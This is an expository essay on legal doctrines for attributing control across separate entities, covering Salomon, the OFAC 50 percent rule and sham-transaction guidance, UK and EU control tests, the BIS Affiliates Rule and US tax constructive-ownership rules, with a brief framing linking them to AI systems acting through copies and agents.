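# Attributing control across nominally separate entities: legal anti-avoidance doctrines and their use for AI systems

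## Why the law looks behind separate entities

In law, attribution means treating what one person or entity holds or does as if another held or did it. Lawmakers need it because many laws limit or burden whoever has control. For example, a sanctioned person may not trade, and a shareholder who gains control of a listed company may have to offer to buy out the other shareholders. Someone who spreads control over several companies, relatives, trusts or allies, all separate on paper, can avoid such a law while keeping the power it was meant to regulate. Tax authorities, sanctions offices, competition regulators, accountants and courts use a range of tests to decide when to attribute these separate holdings to one person. The same difficulty arises with an AI system that acts through copies of itself, agents it directs and outside companies.

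All of these tests depart from the default rule that a company is a legal person separate from its owners. That rule favours a person who splits their activities across several companies.

### The separate company

Legal personality allows an organisation to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the money they put into their shares, but the company's creditors cannot pursue them for its remaining debts. Most modern companies have both features, although one does not entail the other. *The Fallacy of Complete Corporate Separateness* (Pargendler, 2024) points out that corporations were legal persons before their shareholders had limited liability.

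The leading case on both is the House of Lords' *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd*, decided in November 1896 and reported in 1897. Aron Salomon, a London boot manufacturer, sold his solvent business to a new company in 1892. The Companies Act 1862 required at least seven members, so Salomon, his wife, a daughter and four sons took one share each. Salomon then took another 20,000, which gave him 20,001 of the 20,007 shares. The company paid £10,000 of the purchase price in debentures, a form of secured debt that ranks ahead of debts to ordinary suppliers. After strikes and a slump in the boot trade, Salomon borrowed £5,000 from Edmund Broderip against the debentures and lent it to the company, but the company still failed. Its assets covered Broderip's loan and left about £1,055, which Salomon claimed under the debentures. The unsecured creditors, whom the company owed £7,733, stood to receive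 nothing.

The trial judge ordered Salomon to cover those debts, reasoning that the company was merely his agent. The Court of Appeal reached the same result, calling the arrangement a scheme contrary to the true intent of the Act. The House of Lords reversed the decision. Lord Halsbury answered the agency argument by saying that either the company existed in law, in which case the business belonged to it, or it did not, in which case there was no agent. Lord Macnaghten described the company as "a different person altogether" from the people who signed its founding document. The Act required seven members with a share each but did not require them to be independent of one another, so relatives and even nominees counted as real shareholders. Creditors who wanted to know who held the shares could have read the register.

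*Salomon* is usually taught as a case about debt, but it also concerns a minimum membership requirement that one man met with six relatives. If the Act had treated his wife's and children's shares as his own, Salomon would have counted as one member and could not have formed the company. Lord Herschell accepted that Parliament might have required each member to have a substantial interest if it had foreseen a company like this one, but he would not write that condition into the Act. Legislators have since written many conditions of this kind. The judgment does not prevent them from doing so, but it does give courts a reason to hesitate where a statute contains no such condition.

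The law has good reasons to respect the separation in ordinary cases. In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, Kraakman and Hansmann (2000) treat limited liability as less important than the reverse protection, which keeps the owners' personal creditors away from the company's assets. A supplier can then judge the company's finances without investigating those of every shareholder. Morgan Ricks questions this theory in *Organizational Law as Commitment Device*, but describes it as the dominant view among business law scholars.

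*Veil Peeking* (Pargendler, 2021) distinguishes the separation of assets from what it calls regulatory partitioning, which means that shareholders' duties, penalties and legal characteristics do not pass to the company. Pargendler's example is Alice, a French entrepreneur with a few shares in Apple. If Alice has promised not to compete with someone, Apple may still compete with them. If a conviction bars her from federal contracts, Apple can still bid for them, and her nationality does not make Apple French. Without this separation, the value of a share would depend on who else owned shares, and large companies with changing shareholders would be very hard to run. The rule is also easy to apply.

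Now suppose Alice controls Apple. Lawmakers and courts sometimes extend her promise, her exclusion from contracts and her nationality to the company, because otherwise she could do through Apple whatever the law forbids her to do herself. Whether they do depends on the rule's purpose, which is why Pargendler (2020), in *The Corporation as a Nexus for Regulation*, calls corporate separateness an "on-and-off" construct. Pargendler criticises the inference from "the company is a distinct person" to "the company is insulated from its owners for every purpose". British judges avoided that inference during the First World War in *Daimler v Continental Tyre*. They accepted *Salomon* but still treated a British-registered company under German control as German under the wartime ban on trading with the enemy.

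Courts do not always take this view. In *Dole Food v Patrickson* the US Supreme Court refused to extend a foreign government's immunity to companies that the government controlled indirectly, and remarked that courts only rarely pierce the corporate veil, which means holding shareholders liable for their company's debts. Pargendler objects that the court confused this exceptional remedy with looking at who stands behind a company, which she considers routine. She cites many examples from tax, competition law, sanctions, investment treaties and other areas. These are good evidence that the practice is widespread across fields, but weaker evidence of how often courts agree to it when no statute addresses the question. Her comparison of countries in *The New Corporate Law of Corporate Groups* (2023) does support treating the two separately, because how readily a country's law held shareholders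 liable did not directly correlate with how readily it extended shareholder rights to the companies that a parent controls.

### Splitting a holding

Suppose a law forbids any person to hold more than 10 percent of the votes in a bank without permission. An investor wants 18 percent, so she sets up two companies, North and South, owns all of both, and has each buy 9 percent. The bank's register now lists two holders, both under the limit. An official who checks each holder separately will find nothing wrong, even though the investor controls 18 percent of the votes.

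To catch this, the official needs two operations. Attribution treats North's 9 percent and South's 9 percent as the investor's. Aggregation adds them and compares the total, 18 percent, with the 10 percent limit. Attribution gives the official a reason to add these two companies' holdings and not those of the bank's other shareholders, but each holding is under the limit until they are added.

The usual reason is ownership, a legal claim to shares or assets that officials can normally express as a percentage. Control is the power to decide what an entity does, and it need not rest on ownership. Suppose the investor sells 60 percent of North and of South to passive outsiders but keeps a contractual right to appoint both boards. Her ownership through each company is now 40 percent of 9 percent, or 3.6 percent, for a total of 7.2 percent, well under the limit. But the boards she appoints still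 cast 18 percent of the votes. Someone with a legal majority of the votes has de jure control, while someone who decides in practice without that majority has de facto control. The investor began with de jure control of North and South and now has de facto control. She would pass a test based only on ownership or only on holding a majority.

Attribution can also run in different directions:

- Upward attribution moves something from a company to the people behind it. North's bank shares count as the investor's, or a court makes a shareholder pay the company's debts.
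- Downward attribution gives the company a duty or characteristic of its owner. In the English case *Jones v Lipman*, a man who had agreed to sell a property transferred it to a new company of his own to avoid completing the sale, and the court held the company to his promise.
- Sideways attribution links persons who do not own one another, such as spouses, sister companies or two investors who agree to vote together.

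The direction of attribution affects how much evidence the law should require. Making a shareholder pay a company's debts removes limited liability, whereas treating a company as sanctioned or foreign because of its owner does not expose the owner's personal assets, so Pargendler argues that the two need different criteria. Sideways links can be hard to prove because there may be no shareholding to trace, leaving officials to rely on family ties, agreements or conduct.

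Attribution can also benefit the parties concerned. US antitrust law counts a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary as a single entity, so the Supreme Court has held that the two cannot conspire with each other.

### Rules, standards and presumptions

The drafter of an attribution test must choose how precise to make it. A bright-line rule depends on a fixed, measurable fact, such as ownership of 50 percent. Under an open standard, the decision-maker weighs all the circumstances to decide, for instance, whether one company "controls" another in substance.

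Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the two by cost. Rules generally cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content in advance. Standards generally cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the official or judge who later assesses what they did. It follows that the number of decisions matters a great deal. If a rule costs R to write and r to apply, and a standard costs S to write and s to apply, the rule is cheaper overall once the number of decisions n satisfies

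n > (R − S) / (s − r).

As an invented example, a rule might cost $1,000,000 to write and $100 per decision to apply, while a standard might cost $100,000 to write and $1,000 per decision to apply. The rule becomes cheaper after 1,000 decisions. Banks that check customers against a sanctions list are far past any such break-even point, but a government that reviews a modest number of foreign takeovers may not be.

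Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. This is less of an advantage when the aim is to stop avoidance. Under a 50 percent rule, an honest trader knows which companies to refuse, but someone trying to get around the rule also knows that 49.9 percent ownership falls outside it.

Any test will sometimes attribute control where there is none (over-inclusion) and sometimes miss control that exists (under-inclusion). Imagine 100 shareholders who each hold between 25 and 50 percent of a different company, 30 of whom control it in practice. A rule that requires a majority misses all 30, while a rule set at 25 percent catches them but also wrongly catches the other 70. Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. Reducing both requires more facts about each shareholder, which cost money to collect. Kaplow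 separates the question of how detailed a test should be from the choice between rules and standards. A rule can be detailed and a standard crude, so it is misleading to blame rules as such for errors that come from using too few facts.

How serious each error is depends on its consequences. Wrongly requiring a shareholder to pay a company's debts could ruin the shareholder, while a mistaken demand for a disclosure form is only a nuisance.

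A presumption is a compromise between the two forms. The law draws a conclusion from a stated fact unless the other side disproves that conclusion. If the 25 percent threshold in the example were only a presumption, all 100 shareholders would initially count as controllers, and the 70 could bring evidence that they are not. This puts the expense of proof on the people who already have the documents. It works only if they have a realistic chance of succeeding, because otherwise the presumption has the same effect as a bright-line rule.

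### The order of work

The bank investor's case can also show the order in which to carry out an attribution exercise. The cheaper enquiries come first.

1. Name the limit and its purpose. The 10 percent limit exists so that no one can sway the bank without the regulator's approval. Votes therefore matter more than dividends, and the official should count votes.
2. Count holdings. While the investor owns all of North and South, the register and a simple addition are enough to reach 18 percent.
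3. Look for control without holdings. Once she has sold most of both companies, the official has to read the contracts and find out who appoints the boards.
4. Look for joint action. If South belongs to a friend and not to the investor, neither ownership nor contracts will connect the two stakes. An understanding about how to vote might.
5. Decide the consequence. The regulator could suspend the extra votes, order a sale or impose a fine. A severe consequence calls for stronger evidence at the earlier steps.
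6. Test what remains against the purpose of the law. The investor may have found an arrangement that none of the specific tests covers. Some legal systems allow officials to disregard it if it defeats the purpose identified at the start. This power comes last because it is the least predictable, and because the judges in *Salomon* had a fair point about purposes that Parliament never wrote down.

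The table lists the main doctrines and measures, broadly in this order. Fixed percentages are more common where the task is to count holdings.

| Doctrine or measure | Trigger | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sanctions 50 percent rule | Sanctioned persons own shares in a company | 50 percent or more in total | Sanctions extend to the company |
| Constructive ownership in US tax | A relative or related entity holds shares | Varies with the relationship | The taxpayer counts as owner of those shares |
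| Measures of voting control | A holder's votes exceed its investment | A cut-off that the analyst chooses | The holder counts as the controller; no legal effect by itself |
| US foreign investment review | A foreign person gains power over a US business's important decisions | No fixed percentage | The government can impose conditions or block the deal |
| Consolidation of special purpose entities | A company directs an entity's main activities and has a significant stake in its results | No fixed percentage | The entity's assets and debts enter the company's accounts |
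| Acting in concert | Shareholders cooperate to gain or consolidate control | Varies by country; 30 percent of votes in the UK | A duty to bid for the remaining shares |
| Inferred coordination in competition law | Competitors align their conduct without an explicit agreement | No number; parallel conduct plus further evidence | Liability for collusion |
| Parent liability in EU competition law | A parent exercises decisive influence over its subsidiary | Presumption at or near 100 percent ownership | The parent is liable for the subsidiary's infringement |
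| Veil piercing | A shareholder abuses the company's separate form | Open standard | The shareholder pays the company's debts |
| General anti-avoidance rules | An arrangement gains a tax advantage that defeats the law's purpose | Open standard | The tax authority cancels the advantage |

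## Adding up ownership through chains of companies: the sanctions 50 percent rule

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, administers American financial sanctions and publishes a list of sanctioned people and companies, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List). US persons must freeze, or "block", any property of a listed person that comes into their possession, and they may not deal in it without OFAC's permission. A rich person can own more companies than OFAC can list, and can quickly set up new ones. OFAC therefore treats a company as blocked, whether or not it is on the list, if blocked persons own 50 percent or more of it in total, directly or indirectly. Banks and traders have to work out for themselves which unlisted companies are blocked.

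### The calculation

The rule is easiest to follow as a procedure that repeats:

1. Start with everyone on the SDN List. This is the blocked set.
2. For each company outside the set, add up the shares that members of the set hold in it directly.
3. If the total is 50 percent or more, put the company in the set.
4. Go back to step 2 with the larger set, and stop when a full round adds nothing.

In symbols, let w(i, j) be the fraction of company j that i owns directly, and let B₀ be the listed persons. Each round produces

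Bₖ₊₁ = Bₖ together with every j for which Σ w(i, j) ≥ 0.5, summing over all i in Bₖ.

The procedure always ends, because there are finitely many companies and every round but the last adds at least one.

The table sets out the examples OFAC uses to illustrate the rule in its FAQ 401, with X as the listed person. The last column gives X's economic stake, which an investor would calculate by multiplying the percentages along each chain and adding the results.

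| Holdings | Company in question | OFAC's count | Blocked? | Economic stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X owns 50% of A; A owns 50% of B | B | 50% | Yes | 25% |
| X owns 50% of A and 50% of B; A and B each own 25% of C | C | 50% | Yes | 25% |
| X owns 50% of A and 10% of B; A owns 40% of B | B | 50% | Yes | 30% |
| X owns 50% of A and 25% of B; A and B each own 25% of C | C | 25% | No | 18.75% |
| X owns 25% of A and 25% of B; A and B each own 50% of C | C | 0% | No | 25% |

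In the third row, A joins the set in the first round because X owns half of it. B does not, because X is the only blocked holder so far and owns 10 percent of B. In the second round, A's 40 percent counts as well, which brings the blocked share of B to exactly 50 percent. An investor would instead value X's claim on B at 10 percent plus half of 40 percent, or 30 percent.

Once A is blocked, everything A owns is blocked too, including its entire holding in B, so OFAC does not multiply the percentages along the chain. A stake held through another company therefore counts in full or not at all. A practitioners' note, *OFAC Calculation Indirect Ownership 50 Rule*, calls this method "extremely idiosyncratic". In the first, second and fifth rows of the table, X has the same 25 percent economic stake, yet the company is blocked in only two of them. If X owned half of the first company in a chain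 of four, and each company owned half of the next, X would have a claim to 6.25 percent of the last company's profits, and that company would still be blocked. If X owned 49 percent of a company that owned all of another, X would have a claim to 49 percent of the second company's profits, but OFAC would count X's stake in it as zero.

The method makes more sense as a rough guide to power than as a measure of wealth, because whoever can direct A can vote all of A's shares in B, including the part that belongs economically to A's other owners. But OFAC counts ownership, not votes, and someone who owns exactly half of a company may be unable to outvote the other owners. Measures based on voting power treat this case differently.

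Circular holdings need more care. Suppose X, a listed person, owns 25 percent of both A and B, A owns 30 percent of B, and B owns 30 percent of A. The procedure starts from the listed persons and counts only X's 25 percent of each company, so neither is blocked. If someone instead assumed that both were blocked, each would have 55 percent of its ownership in blocked hands, which would appear to confirm the assumption. Starting from the listed persons avoids this circular reasoning, but it may miss a group in which X and friendly managers use the cross-holdings to keep outsiders from power.

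### Several owners, and the cut to 49 percent

OFAC did not always add together the stakes of different listed parties. According to White & Case's *OFAC Issues Revised Guidance*, OFAC set out a presumption in February 2008 that a listed party has an interest in any entity of which it owns at least half. It informally told businesses that smaller stakes held by several listed parties did not combine to block a company. Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* (2014) also reports that the earlier guidance did not combine these stakes. Two listed parties could therefore own 98 percent of a company, 49 percent each, without causing it to be blocked.

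On August 13, 2014, OFAC closed this gap with its *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons*. OFAC now adds together the stakes of all blocked persons. It does not have to show that they act together, so even the combined stakes of two rivals can cause a company to be blocked. This makes the rule over-inclusive as a test of control. The rule is easier to defend if its purpose is to keep money from sanctioned people, since half or more of the company's value belongs to them whether or not they cooperate.

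Aggregation does not stop a blocked owner from freeing a company by selling shares to someone who is not on the list. Suppose X owns 60 percent of a trading company and sells an 11 percent stake to an unlisted business associate. The blocked total drops to 49 percent, so the company is no longer blocked, and neither are any subsidiaries that were blocked only because of their parent. X's remaining shares are still blocked property, but the company can open accounts and sign contracts. The total is the same even if X keeps a contractual right to choose the directors. According to the law firm Davis Polk, OFAC's long-standing position was that a blocked person's power to direct an entity was not enough by itself to block it.

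This escape has limits. X cannot deal with US persons through the company, and OFAC can list a company by name if X controls it. If X's shares are in the United States or in a US person's hands, an unauthorised transfer after designation has no effect on the block, according to OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026). The sale therefore has to take place before designation or outside US jurisdiction, and X really has to give up the shares.

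It is harder to establish how often owners do this than how they could do it. OFAC's enforcement cases show arrangements that investigators discovered, so successful ones are less likely to appear. A useful firm-level study would compare ownership registers before and after designations and look for an unusual number of stakes just below 50 percent, using similar unsanctioned owners as a control group. The results would still be hard to interpret. A shareholder might sell because banks and customers had become nervous, and a register would not show whether the buyer was a friend holding the shares on the seller's behalf.

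### Looking past the percentage

OFAC can also reach such arrangements by finding that a blocked person still has an interest in property that formally belongs to someone else. Its main example is Heritage Trust, which held the American assets of the Russian businessman Suleiman Kerimov. OFAC (2025) gives the history in its penalty notice against GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm. The trust was formed in Delaware in July 2017, nine months before OFAC sanctioned Kerimov. Layers of companies held formal title to its investments. In June 2022 OFAC notified the trust that its property, worth about $1.3 billion, was blocked, which stopped an imminent transfer of the assets out of the country.

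In 2016, GVA obtained $20 million from Kerimov to invest in a US company. Its managers twice visited his estate in France to discuss the investment, and he agreed to it in person. The money came from Prosperity Investments, a Guernsey partnership, and from then on GVA dealt with Kerimov's nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev, whom OFAC did not list until November 2022. After OFAC designated Kerimov in April 2018, GVA asked for legal advice. The lawyers concluded that Prosperity was not blocked because no listed person nominally owned half of it, but they warned GVA that no sale or transfer of the shares could involve Kerimov, even indirectly.

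GVA nevertheless kept consulting the nephew. When it tried to sell the stake in 2019, it sent him the proposed terms before officially proposing the sale to the trust's US fiduciary, who formally had to approve it. This is strong evidence of who GVA thought made the decisions, and it would not appear in any share register. OFAC rejected the lawyers' conclusion about Prosperity and in June 2025 imposed the statutory maximum penalty of $215,988,868. About $2 million of that was for failing to answer a subpoena properly, and the rest was for the sanctions violations.

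A second firm, IPI Partners, had less direct dealings. The Chicago private equity firm, which invests in data centres, accepted Kerimov money in 2017 and 2018 and kept the investments for four years after his designation, according to OFAC (2025). CM Trade Law's *OFAC Fines U.S. Private Equity Fund for Russian Sanctions Violations* (2025) reports that a Kerimov family trust had committed $25 million to an IPI fund, and that the case covered 51 apparent violations. IPI settled for $11,485,352 in December 2025. It too had legal advice based on the 50 percent threshold, as well as written assurances that the investing entity was not acting for sanctioned persons. LexBlog reports that IPI had not told its outside lawyers about its meetings with Kerimov and his representatives, and that OFAC classed the violations as non-egregious.

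The week after, OFAC announced a $1,092,000 settlement with a lawyer and former US government official who had served as fiduciary of a trust connected to a sanctioned oligarch. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* notes that the fiduciary had also received advice that the trust did not appear to be blocked. OFAC responded that, given their personal experience of the oligarch and his network, the fiduciary should have realised that the oligarch still controlled decisions through a proxy.

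Vladimir Potanin, another Russian businessman, transferred his Cypriot holding company, Sentimare Enterprises, to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each with one of his four minor children as its only beneficiary. The United States sanctioned Potanin in December 2022. OFAC later concluded that he had kept an interest in the foundations, and it stopped their funds from moving through American banks. In June 2024 the United States sanctioned Sentimare and the foundations by name, on the ground that Potanin controlled them. This listing meant that banks no longer had to judge for themselves who was behind these entities.

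OFAC drew these cases together in its advisory of March 31, 2026. The advisory defines a sham transaction as one in which a blocked person gives up property only on paper, and lists seven warning signs:

- The terms are not commercially reasonable, for instance because the buyer paid too little.
- The property went to a relative or close associate.
- The transfer has no clear purpose, or the new owner lacks relevant experience.
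- The structure is needlessly complex and runs through higher-risk jurisdictions.
- The blocked person is still involved in using, managing or disposing of the property.
- The transfer took place shortly before or after the designation.
- People who should know about the blocked person's role give evasive answers.

No sign or combination of signs is conclusive. The advisory tells businesses to weigh all the circumstances, so it sets an open standard in the sense of the previous section. It has no legal force of its own and describes itself as a supplement to the 50 percent rule. It directs businesses to use the signs when information suggests a blocked person had a prior, documented interest in the property, so it does not require the same enquiry into every customer.

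### Has the line moved?

Davis Polk argues that OFAC has weakened a clear rule that firms relied on. In its view, OFAC deliberately made the 50 percent rule clear and workable, even though this limited the rule's reach. Earlier guidance warned about sham sales, but Davis Polk understood this to mean sales in which the blocked person secretly kept ownership. The new advisory refers to interests of any kind, and Davis Polk fears that this exception could become broad enough to defeat the rule. It also points out that the warning signs have innocent explanations. Wealthy people put assets in trust for their children for many reasons, and an owner who is genuinely selling out because of sanctions will naturally do so around the time of designation.

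OFAC does not respond to this objection directly. It says it applies "functional definitions" of interest and property interest, based on practical and economic reality rather than legal form. The 2014 guidance supports this, since it already defined blocked property broadly enough to include future and contingent interests. Jenner & Block reconciles the two positions by reading the 50 percent rule as "a floor, not a ceiling". On this reading, a company is blocked if blocked persons own half or more of it, but a blocked person with a smaller stake may still have an interest in particular property that the company holds.

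That distinction is coherent, but it makes the rule much less useful. A trader who has checked the percentages wants to know that the deal may go ahead. Under the newer approach, the trader can use them to establish that a deal is prohibited, but not that it is allowed.

The cases are less alarming for ordinary traders than Davis Polk suggests. GVA's managers had met Kerimov, its lawyers had warned about indirect involvement, and IPI's lawyers had not heard the most important facts, so these are poor examples of innocent reliance on a percentage. OFAC also gives some guidance on how to resolve a warning sign in the parties' favour, although Davis Polk says it gives none. Under its advisory, a sale between unrelated parties, at market value and in a competitive market, tends to show a real transfer. Davis Polk's complaint is justified for gifts to family trusts, because the advisory gives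 trustees no comparable way to show that the money truly belongs to the children.

### Ownership or control in Britain and Europe

British and EU sanctions law tests for control as well as ownership. Under regulation 7 of the UK's Russia sanctions regulations of 2019, a person owns or controls a company if either of two conditions is met. The first is that the person holds more than half of the company's shares or votes, or can appoint or remove a majority of its board. The second is that it is reasonable to expect that the person could, if they chose, get the company's affairs conducted as they wish, in most cases or in significant respects, by whatever means. EU guidance combines a 50 percent ownership test with signs of control, such as the power to appoint most of the board or to use the company's assets as one's own.

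X, who sold down to 49 percent but kept the right to choose the directors, would therefore be caught by both of these tests but not by OFAC's count. The British rule is narrower in other respects. A holding of exactly 50 percent does not meet its ownership condition, and UK guidance does not simply add together the stakes of different sanctioned persons unless they have, for instance, a joint arrangement.

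*Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust*, decided by the Court of Appeal in October 2023, showed the drawback of the second British condition. National Bank Trust, almost wholly owned by the Central Bank of Russia, was suing the businessman Boris Mints and others in London. The defendants argued that the case should stop because two sanctioned people, President Putin and the central bank's governor, controlled the claimant. The court allowed the claim to continue for other reasons, but said that Putin did control National Bank Trust within the meaning of regulation 7, because the wording has no exception for power that comes from political office. Sir Julian Flaux, who gave the leading judgment, recognised that on this reading Putin might control every company in Russia. He thought that if this was absurd, it was up to the government to change the law.

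These remarks were not needed for the decision, so they did not bind later judges. Weeks later, in *Litasco v Der Mond Oil*, the Swiss trading arm of the Russian oil company Lukoil sued a customer for unpaid debts. The customer argued that Putin controlled Litasco, but Mr Justice Foxton disagreed. He read the test as covering influence that a sanctioned person already has over a company's affairs, not influence the person has the power to acquire. Putin could perhaps seize control of Litasco, but he did not yet have it. Foxton also distinguished Litasco from National Bank Trust, which he treated as an arm of the Russian state. Government guidance published the same month similarly rejected the idea that Putin controls every Russian company merely because he is president.

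Foxton's reading gives a more sensible result, though it fits poorly with the words "if they chose". Anyone who drafts a control test faces this difficulty. A test that counts only instructions actually given will miss an owner whose managers know what he wants without being told. Counting what he could do if he tried would catch him, but such a test may have no natural limit where the person is very powerful. OFAC avoids the problem by using a percentage of ownership, which helps to explain why another American agency copied its rule.

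### The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, restricts exports to companies on its Entity List. Until 2025 these restrictions covered a listed company and its branches but not its "legally distinct" subsidiaries, which BIS had to list separately. In *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (Federal Register, 2025), BIS explained that listed companies could set up new foreign companies to receive the goods, which it would then have to find and list too. Listed companies could thus exploit the separateness recognized in *Salomon* by registering new companies faster than BIS could list them.

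The Affiliates Rule, effective September 29, 2025, replaced that approach with OFAC's method. It automatically extended restrictions to any foreign company if listed parties together owned at least 50 percent of it. In the bureau's example, listed companies A and B own 35 and 15 percent of C, so C is restricted, and so is D, because C owns half of it. If the owners were subject to different restrictions, the strictest applied, even if the owner subject to them held the smaller stake.

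BIS borrowed the method partly because exporters already used it for OFAC's sanctions, but it warned that checking ownership would take longer than checking names. The government's consolidated screening list would no longer be complete. An exporter who knew that a listed party owned part of a customer, but not how much, would have to find out, obtain a licence or qualify for an exception before shipping. In effect, this puts the risk of missing information on the exporter. Control without enough ownership did not trigger the rule, but BIS treated a significant minority stake or overlapping board membership as a reason for further checks. It invited comments on whether 50 percent was too high.

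The rule applied for only six weeks before BIS suspended it on November 10, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). BIS estimated that a year's suspension would mean 245 fewer licence applications. That figure indicates the amount of paperwork but not how many companies the rule reached, because exporters can drop a customer instead of applying for a licence. According to National Law Review (2026), the suspension was part of a wider trade agreement between the United States and China. The rule was due to return on November 10, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) postponed this to January 10, 2027, when the two governments' extended truce ends. BIS did not consider the public comments on the rule before either decision. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, published after the extension, predicts that the rule will remain a bargaining chip. Because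 the suspension was tied to trade negotiations and the rule applied so briefly, its history doesn't show whether the ownership test worked.

BIS has adopted a different test for advanced computing chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since November 19, 2026, on data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. A customer is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capability, and that BIS adds up the computing power of digitally linked data centres. An operator therefore cannot get below the threshold simply by dividing the same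 capacity among several buildings.

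## Counting shares held by relatives and related companies in US tax

OFAC ignores family ties when it applies its 50 percent rule, so a sanctioned man who gives all his shares in a company to his daughter reduces his percentage to zero. Under US tax law, the daughter's shares still count as her father's for many purposes, even if the two are estranged. Tax lawyers call this constructive ownership.

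The main rules are in section 318 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Constructive ownership of stock*. They apply only where another tax provision invokes them. One such provision covers companies that buy back their own shares. A shareholder who gives up a real part of the business in a buyback generally pays tax as she would on a sale. But if her husband and children hold all the other shares, the family still owns the whole company, and the payment is more like a dividend.

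### Owning other people's shares

Section 318 attributes shares in four ways:

1. **Family.** A person counts as owning the shares of their spouse, children, grandchildren and parents. Siblings are not on the list, and neither are grandparents, so a grandmother counts as owning her grandson's shares but he does not count as owning hers.
2. **Upward, from an entity to its owners.** Partners, and the beneficiaries of trusts and estates, count as owning a proportionate part of the entity's shares. For companies there is a threshold. Someone with at least 50 percent of a company by value counts as owning that percentage of the shares it holds, while someone with less counts as owning none of them.
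3. **Downward, from owners to an entity.** A company counts as owning all the shares of anyone who has at least 50 percent of it by value, with no reduction for the part of the company that belongs to others. Partnerships and estates count as owning whatever their partners or beneficiaries own. The same goes for trusts, except where a beneficiary has only a remote contingent interest, worth 5 percent or less of the trust's property.
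4. **Options.** Anyone with an option to buy shares counts as already owning them, and an option to acquire an option has the same effect. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Constructive ownership as actual ownership; exceptions* (2010), A and B each own 50 of a company's 100 shares. A has an option on 25 of B's shares and an option to acquire an option on the other 25, so A counts as owning all 100.

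These links can form chains, because shares attributed to someone under one rule normally count as their own when the next rule applies. Two limits keep the chains from continuing indefinitely. Shares attributed to a person under the family rule cannot be attributed to another relative under the same rule. Shares attributed from an owner to an entity cannot then be attributed to the entity's other owners. Congress closed this second route, called "sidewise attribution", in 1964.

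A hypothetical company, Harbor, has 100 shares. Anna holds 10, her husband Ben 15, their daughter Clara 20 and Anna's brother David 15. Another company, Quay, holds the remaining 40. Anna and an unrelated business partner, Frank, each own half of Quay. Anna and David's parents are dead.

| Holder | Shares on Harbor's register | Shares under section 318 | How the count arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 65 | Her 10, Ben's 15, Clara's 20 and half of Quay's 40 |
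| Ben | 15 | 65 | The same shares, by way of his wife and daughter |
| Clara | 20 | 65 | The same shares, by way of her parents |
| David | 15 | 15 | No link to his sister |
| Quay | 40 | 85 | Its 40 and the 45 that Anna, Ben and Clara hold |
| Frank | 0 | 20 | Half of Quay's 40 |

The third column adds up to far more than 100. This is not a problem, because a tax provision applies its test to each holder's percentage separately.

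If Anna sold 1 percent of Quay to Frank, she would fall below the 50 percent threshold and lose all 20 of the shares attributed to her through Quay. Her total would drop from 65 to 45, less than a majority. Frank's case shows why Congress limited sidewise attribution in 1964. Without that limit, he would count as owning half of Quay's 85 shares, or 42.5, most of them because of the family of someone he only does business with.

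Now suppose that Anna and David's mother is alive and owns no shares. David's shares count as hers under the family rule, but that rule cannot be applied a second time to count them as Anna's, so Anna's count stays at 65. If the mother had an option to buy David's shares, they would count as hers under the option rule instead. The family rule could then count them as Anna's, and Anna's count would rise to 80.

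Even without an option, Quay's total rises from 85 to 100 shares because of the mother, who holds no shares in either company. She counts as owning Anna's half of Quay, so Quay counts as owning every share she counts as owning, including David's 15. The wording of the section requires this result, but it seems to have little to do with who runs Harbor.

### Splitting a business to multiply tax benefits

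The family rules deal with one person's holding, but tax law also has to deal with one business that presents itself as several. In the early 1970s American companies paid a surtax on their profits, but each company's first $25,000 was exempt. Without a further rule, a business with profits of $250,000 could avoid the surtax by dividing itself into ten companies, each earning $25,000. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Vogel Fertilizer Co* (1982), the law before 1964 allowed or refused the extra exemptions depending on the taxpayer's reasons for the division. Congress then introduced numerical tests for a "controlled group" of companies and allowed each group one exemption.

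The surtax exemption has since disappeared, but the same reasoning applies to other limits. ThinkAdvisor (2024) explains that all employees in a controlled group count as working for one employer when officials test whether a pension plan qualifies for tax benefits. An owner cannot avoid the tests by employing the managers in one company and everyone else in another. The U.S. Senate's text of the 2025 tax act extends this approach to executive pay at listed companies by making the members of a group share a single $1,000,000 allowance for each executive.

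Section 1563, the Internal Revenue Code's *Definitions and special rules*, defines two main types of group. A parent-subsidiary group is a chain of companies in which the parent owns at least 80 percent, by votes or value, of at least one subsidiary, and members of the group own at least 80 percent of each remaining subsidiary. In a brother-sister group, five or fewer people, estates or trusts, rather than a parent company, own more than half of each company. Each owner's stake counts only up to the smallest percentage that owner holds in any of the companies.

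To measure identical ownership, take each person's smallest percentage in any of the companies, then add these figures together. If w(i, j) is person i's fraction of company j, the test is

Σ minⱼ w(i, j) > 0.5, summing over no more than five people.

Suppose a woman owns 60 percent of a bakery and 30 percent of a café, while her partner owns 30 percent of the bakery and 60 percent of the café. Each person's smaller stake is 30 percent, and the two add up to 60 percent, so the businesses form a group. If each person owned all of one business and none of the other, the total would be zero.

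Section 1563 has its own list of relatives. Children under 21 and their parents count as owning each other's shares. Otherwise, a person counts as owning shares held by their parents, grandparents, children or grandchildren only if that person already has more than half of the company. A person doesn't count as owning their spouse's shares if they own none directly and take no part in management, the company earns most of its income from active business, and no restriction on selling the shares favours them or their young children. Married people can therefore run separate businesses without losing separate tax benefits.

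### Vogel Fertilizer and the missing shareholder

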